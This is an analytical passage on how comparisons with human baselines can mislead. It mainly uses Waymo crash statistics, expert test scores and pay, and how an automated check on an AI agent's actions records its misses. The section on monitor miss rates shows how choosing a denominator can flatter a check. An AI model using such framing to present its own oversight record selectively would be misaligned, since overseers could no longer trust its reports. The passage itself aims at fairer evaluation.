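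Waymo's lead is probably too large for this to reverse the conclusion. On the same invented figures, an 82 percent reduction against the average would still be a 68 percent reduction against careful drivers. In real data, trained drivers who drove Waymo's vehicles by hand for 14.4 million miles had 0.55 injury claims per million miles, compared with 1.01 for the general benchmark, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. If the later claims study used a similar benchmark, its 92 percent reduction would be about 85 percent against these trained drivers. Using the benchmark for newer cars lowered the reductions by only 2 percentage points.

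Nearly all the evidence on driverless cars' crash rates comes from Waymo, because it publishes its mileage and other companies publish little or none. This evidence doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safer than people. Chen and Shladover found that Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had a higher crash rate than Waymo. Waymo did nothing wrong by publishing its figures, but treating them as typical of the industry would be a selection error.

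### Who the humans were

Human baselines for other kinds of AI are usually much weaker than the one for driving. Waymo points out that when one sample in a comparison is far bigger than the other, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller one. The smaller sample is the machine's in driving, but it tends to be the human one in tests of expert work, because running a model a thousand times costs less than hiring a thousand specialists.

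For example, suppose five experts average 70 percent on a test, with a standard deviation of 10 points (invented figures). The 95 percent confidence interval for the average of experts in general runs from about 58 to 82 percent. A model that scores 78 percent has beaten these five people's average but may not be better than experts as a group. With fifty experts, the interval would narrow to about 67 to 73 percent, and the model's score would be clearly above the expert average. A developer or critic could also compare the model with the best of the five, and with so few people the best score may be far from the average.

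A time limit can also reverse the result. In the tumour-cell experiment, the pathologists' average error was 13.6 points without a time limit and 15.3 with one. An AI with an average error of 14.5 points would be better than the hurried experts but worse than the unhurried ones. The right comparison is with whichever condition is closer to how the laboratory works. Unhurried experts who also saw an AI's estimate had an average error of 11.7 points, which is the relevant baseline for a hospital choosing between an AI alone and an expert with an AI.

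The meaning of a score can also depend on which people the AI is compared with. If the people whose speed sets METR's time horizons were new to the software, and its regular maintainers were three times as fast, a 12-hour horizon would be 4 hours at the maintainers' speed. Someone deciding whether to replace an outside contractor might want the first figure, while someone deciding whether to replace a maintainer would want the second.

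Participants' pay matters when comparing an AI with people, because poorly paid people may be careless and therefore easy to outperform. An AI that set damages would look very steady beside the online participants in the damages experiments, who earned 20 to 30 cents each, but perhaps not beside judges.

The number of attempts behind a success rate is easy to overlook. A model that solves a problem in 30 percent of attempts will succeed at least once in five independent tries 83 percent of the time. A person who gets one try and succeeds 60 percent of the time looks worse, although she is twice as likely to be right on any given attempt. Giving the model five tries is fair only if someone can easily recognise the right answer among them.

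Driving researchers have tried to agree on such matters in advance. Their RAVE checklist lists good practice for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers, and Waymo says it is being turned into an international standard. Under the checklist, researchers should account for differences in reporting and match the two sets of data as closely as they can. Researchers testing a language model could do the equivalent by giving people and the model the same questions and tools, and by reporting how they recruited the people, how long the people had and what they were paid. Without those details, "better than human experts" could describe any of the comparisons above.

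### One record, several error rates

An overseer can also base a limit on past errors. If human reviewers or an older automated check missed a certain share of problems, she might require a new check to do at least as well. She then has to decide how to express the past record as a rate.

In this example with invented figures, an automated check reviews an AI agent's actions before they happen. Over 100 days, the agent does 20,000 tasks made up of a million actions, 500 of which would be harmful. The check stops 450 of these and misses 50, each in a different task. Twenty of the 500 harmful actions are severe, and the check misses 5 of those. Harmful actions are equally common throughout, but 40 of the misses come in the first 50 days and 10 in the last 50.

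| Way of expressing the record | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per action | 50 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.005% |
| Misses per task | 50 ÷ 20,000 | 0.25% |
| Misses per day | 50 ÷ 100 | One every two days |
| Share of harmful actions missed | 50 ÷ 500 | 10% |
| Share missed in the last 50 days | 10 ÷ 250 | 4% |
| Share of severe actions missed | 5 ÷ 20 | 25% |

A company selling the check could truthfully advertise that it failed on only 0.005 percent of actions, while a critic could say that it let through a quarter of the severe ones. With only 20 severe cases, the long-run share of severe actions let through could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent.

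Each of these rates has a use. The share of harmful actions missed is the best measure of the check. The number of misses per day is closer to measuring the harm to the public, and it doubles if the agent does twice as many tasks. The rate per action is the easiest to improve without making anyone safer. If a new agent splits each task into 200 small actions instead of 50, and the check misses as many harmful ones as before, the rate per action falls by three quarters.

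The choice of period also needs a reason. If engineers repaired the check on day 51, the last 50 days are the better guide to its future performance. If nothing changed that day, someone may have started the count there because it gave a good number. Waymo's record in Phoenix shows how much the period can matter when few miles have been driven. The yearly rates that Teoh and colleagues report put its crash rate below the human rate by 31 percent in 2021, 100 percent in 2022, 66 percent in 2023 and 83 percent in 2024. The 2021 figure is based on one crash and the 2022 figure on none.

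With more miles, the choice of period makes less difference. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave 94 and 82 percent at 220 million miles, and the figures at 271 million are 95 and 82 percent. The serious-injury figure still changes because it depends on few crashes, about 3 so far compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark.

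Even "crashes per mile" can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Driverless fleets count their own crashed vehicles, so they should be compared with the second figure. A fleet with 2.6 per million miles would look 37 percent worse than human drivers against the crash rate and 21 percent better against the crashed-vehicle rate.

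A severity cut-off can mislead when it depends on a company's practices. Safety researchers often treat a crash as serious if a vehicle had to be towed. But robotaxi companies tow any of their cars that can't resume driving autonomously, sometimes because of trivial damage to a sensor. Jang found that sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones when any tow counted. When only a tow of the *other* vehicle counted, the ratio was 0.34. A critic could use the first definition to claim that sideswipes are a particular problem for driverless cars, and a company could use the second to claim the opposite. The second seems fairer, since robotaxi companies' towing practices don't affect whether the other vehicle is towed.

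Recorded error rates also leave out errors that nobody found. If nobody looks for the harmful actions that human reviewers let through, the reviewers' recorded miss rate will be too low, just as police records omit some human crashes. That rate would then be an unfairly strict standard for a new automated check with complete logs. Auditing a random sample of old decisions would give a better figure.

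### From a benchmark to a limit

A human error rate is a record of past performance, so it doesn't determine what an overseer should accept. Waymo says its comparison with human drivers isn't meant to settle what is "safe enough", which it decides by a separate process before it releases new software. Streetsblog USA argues that the human record is far too low a standard. The best argument for a limit near the human rate is that waiting for a safer machine allows harm that could have been prevented. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study in which deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument applies where a machine replaces a person, but not to an AI agent that does work nobody did before.

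An official might accept one injury crash per million miles from robotaxis in San Francisco, based on what she knows about the harm and the benefits. Published rates for human drivers in the city include both 1.27 and 6.71. If she gives the rate she is quoted a weight of 0.3, hearing the lower one raises her limit to about 1.1, and hearing the higher one raises it to about 2.7.

Part of that movement could be legitimate. If she had police-reported crashes in mind and learns that the 6.71 includes unreported ones, she should convert her limit to the new definition, which makes it about 1.5. She might also learn that the streets are more dangerous than she had thought, and decide that any driver there deserves some allowance. But if the definition, the streets and the expected harm stay the same and her limit still follows whichever figure she heard, she is giving that figure too much weight.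 The benchmark she picked may be a good one, but it should not replace her own judgement of how much harm is acceptable.

These driving studies count crashes, and none measured whether quoting a human crash rate changes the rate people will accept from a machine. An experiment like the one proposed for comparison models could test this with the two San Francisco figures. Some officials would see 1.27 crashes per million miles, some 6.71, and some both, with an explanation of why they differ. All would then state the highest rate they would allow under one fixed definition. If the quoted figure had a weight of 0.3 in their answers, the first two groups' limits would differ by about 1.6 crashes per million miles. If the explanation removed most of that difference, regulators could require it. A second version could ask about an AI reviewer and quote a miss rate of 4, 10 or 25 percent, all from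 the same record.

### Choosing before the results are in

An overseer can prevent much of the selection by naming the benchmark before she sees how the system did. Waymo says it does something similar, publishing its benchmarks and methods first, waiting to make each comparison until it calculates that it has enough miles to detect a difference, and then publishing the result. That wait explains why it has no separate figure for deaths. At the human rate in the study by Teoh and colleagues, about 0.02 fatal crash involvements per million miles, its cars should have had about 6 by now. A fleet twice as safe would have had about 3, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

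Even when it publishes a benchmark first, Waymo still chooses which outcomes to put at the top of the page. It also sometimes updates its methods, though it describes the changes in release notes. Anyone can download the data behind its figures and analyze it differently. Early announcements deserve more caution. Waymo (2023) first reported 85 percent fewer injury crashes and 57 percent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the later paper put the reductions at 80 and 55 percent.

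A limit fixed in advance also needs a fixed definition. A regulator who allowed at most 0.5 injury crashes per million miles would approve Waymo using Teoh and colleagues' count of 0.28 but refuse it using Waymo's own count of 0.67. Whoever sets the limit should therefore also specify what counts as an injury crash, where and over how many miles crashes are counted, and which adjustments are made. If a better method turns up later, the developer can report the result both ways for a while to show how much of the change comes from the method.

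It is better still if someone other than the developer chooses the benchmark. Outsiders have no obvious reason to prefer one because it makes Waymo look good, though they don't necessarily pick harsher standards. Teoh and colleagues' 68 percent for police-reported crashes is more favourable to Waymo than the 55 percent in the company's own earlier paper, though their study covers many more miles.

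Choosing the benchmark independently helps less when the developer writes the records. Teoh and colleagues relied on companies' own descriptions of each incident, some of which give little detail. Jang used a language model to apply a similar rule, and the model classed 46 percent of the incidents in which a police agency was named as not worth reporting, because the description never mentioned the police. Teoh and colleagues also found that police were involved in 16 percent of the incidents they had judged too minor. If their rates of police involvement hold for Waymo's driverless cars, counting every incident that involved police would give about 83 crashes instead of 64, and a reduction of about 59 percent instead of 68. That count may be too harsh, since people might call the police about a scratched robotaxi when they wouldn't about a neighbour's car.

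Regulators could reduce this dependence by asking companies for facts instead of descriptions. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage every month for each location, use the same injury scale as the police and record damage in standard categories. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be logs that record each task, action and failure in a fixed format and go to the person who sets the limit. She could then calculate the error rate herself, using the definition she had already written down.
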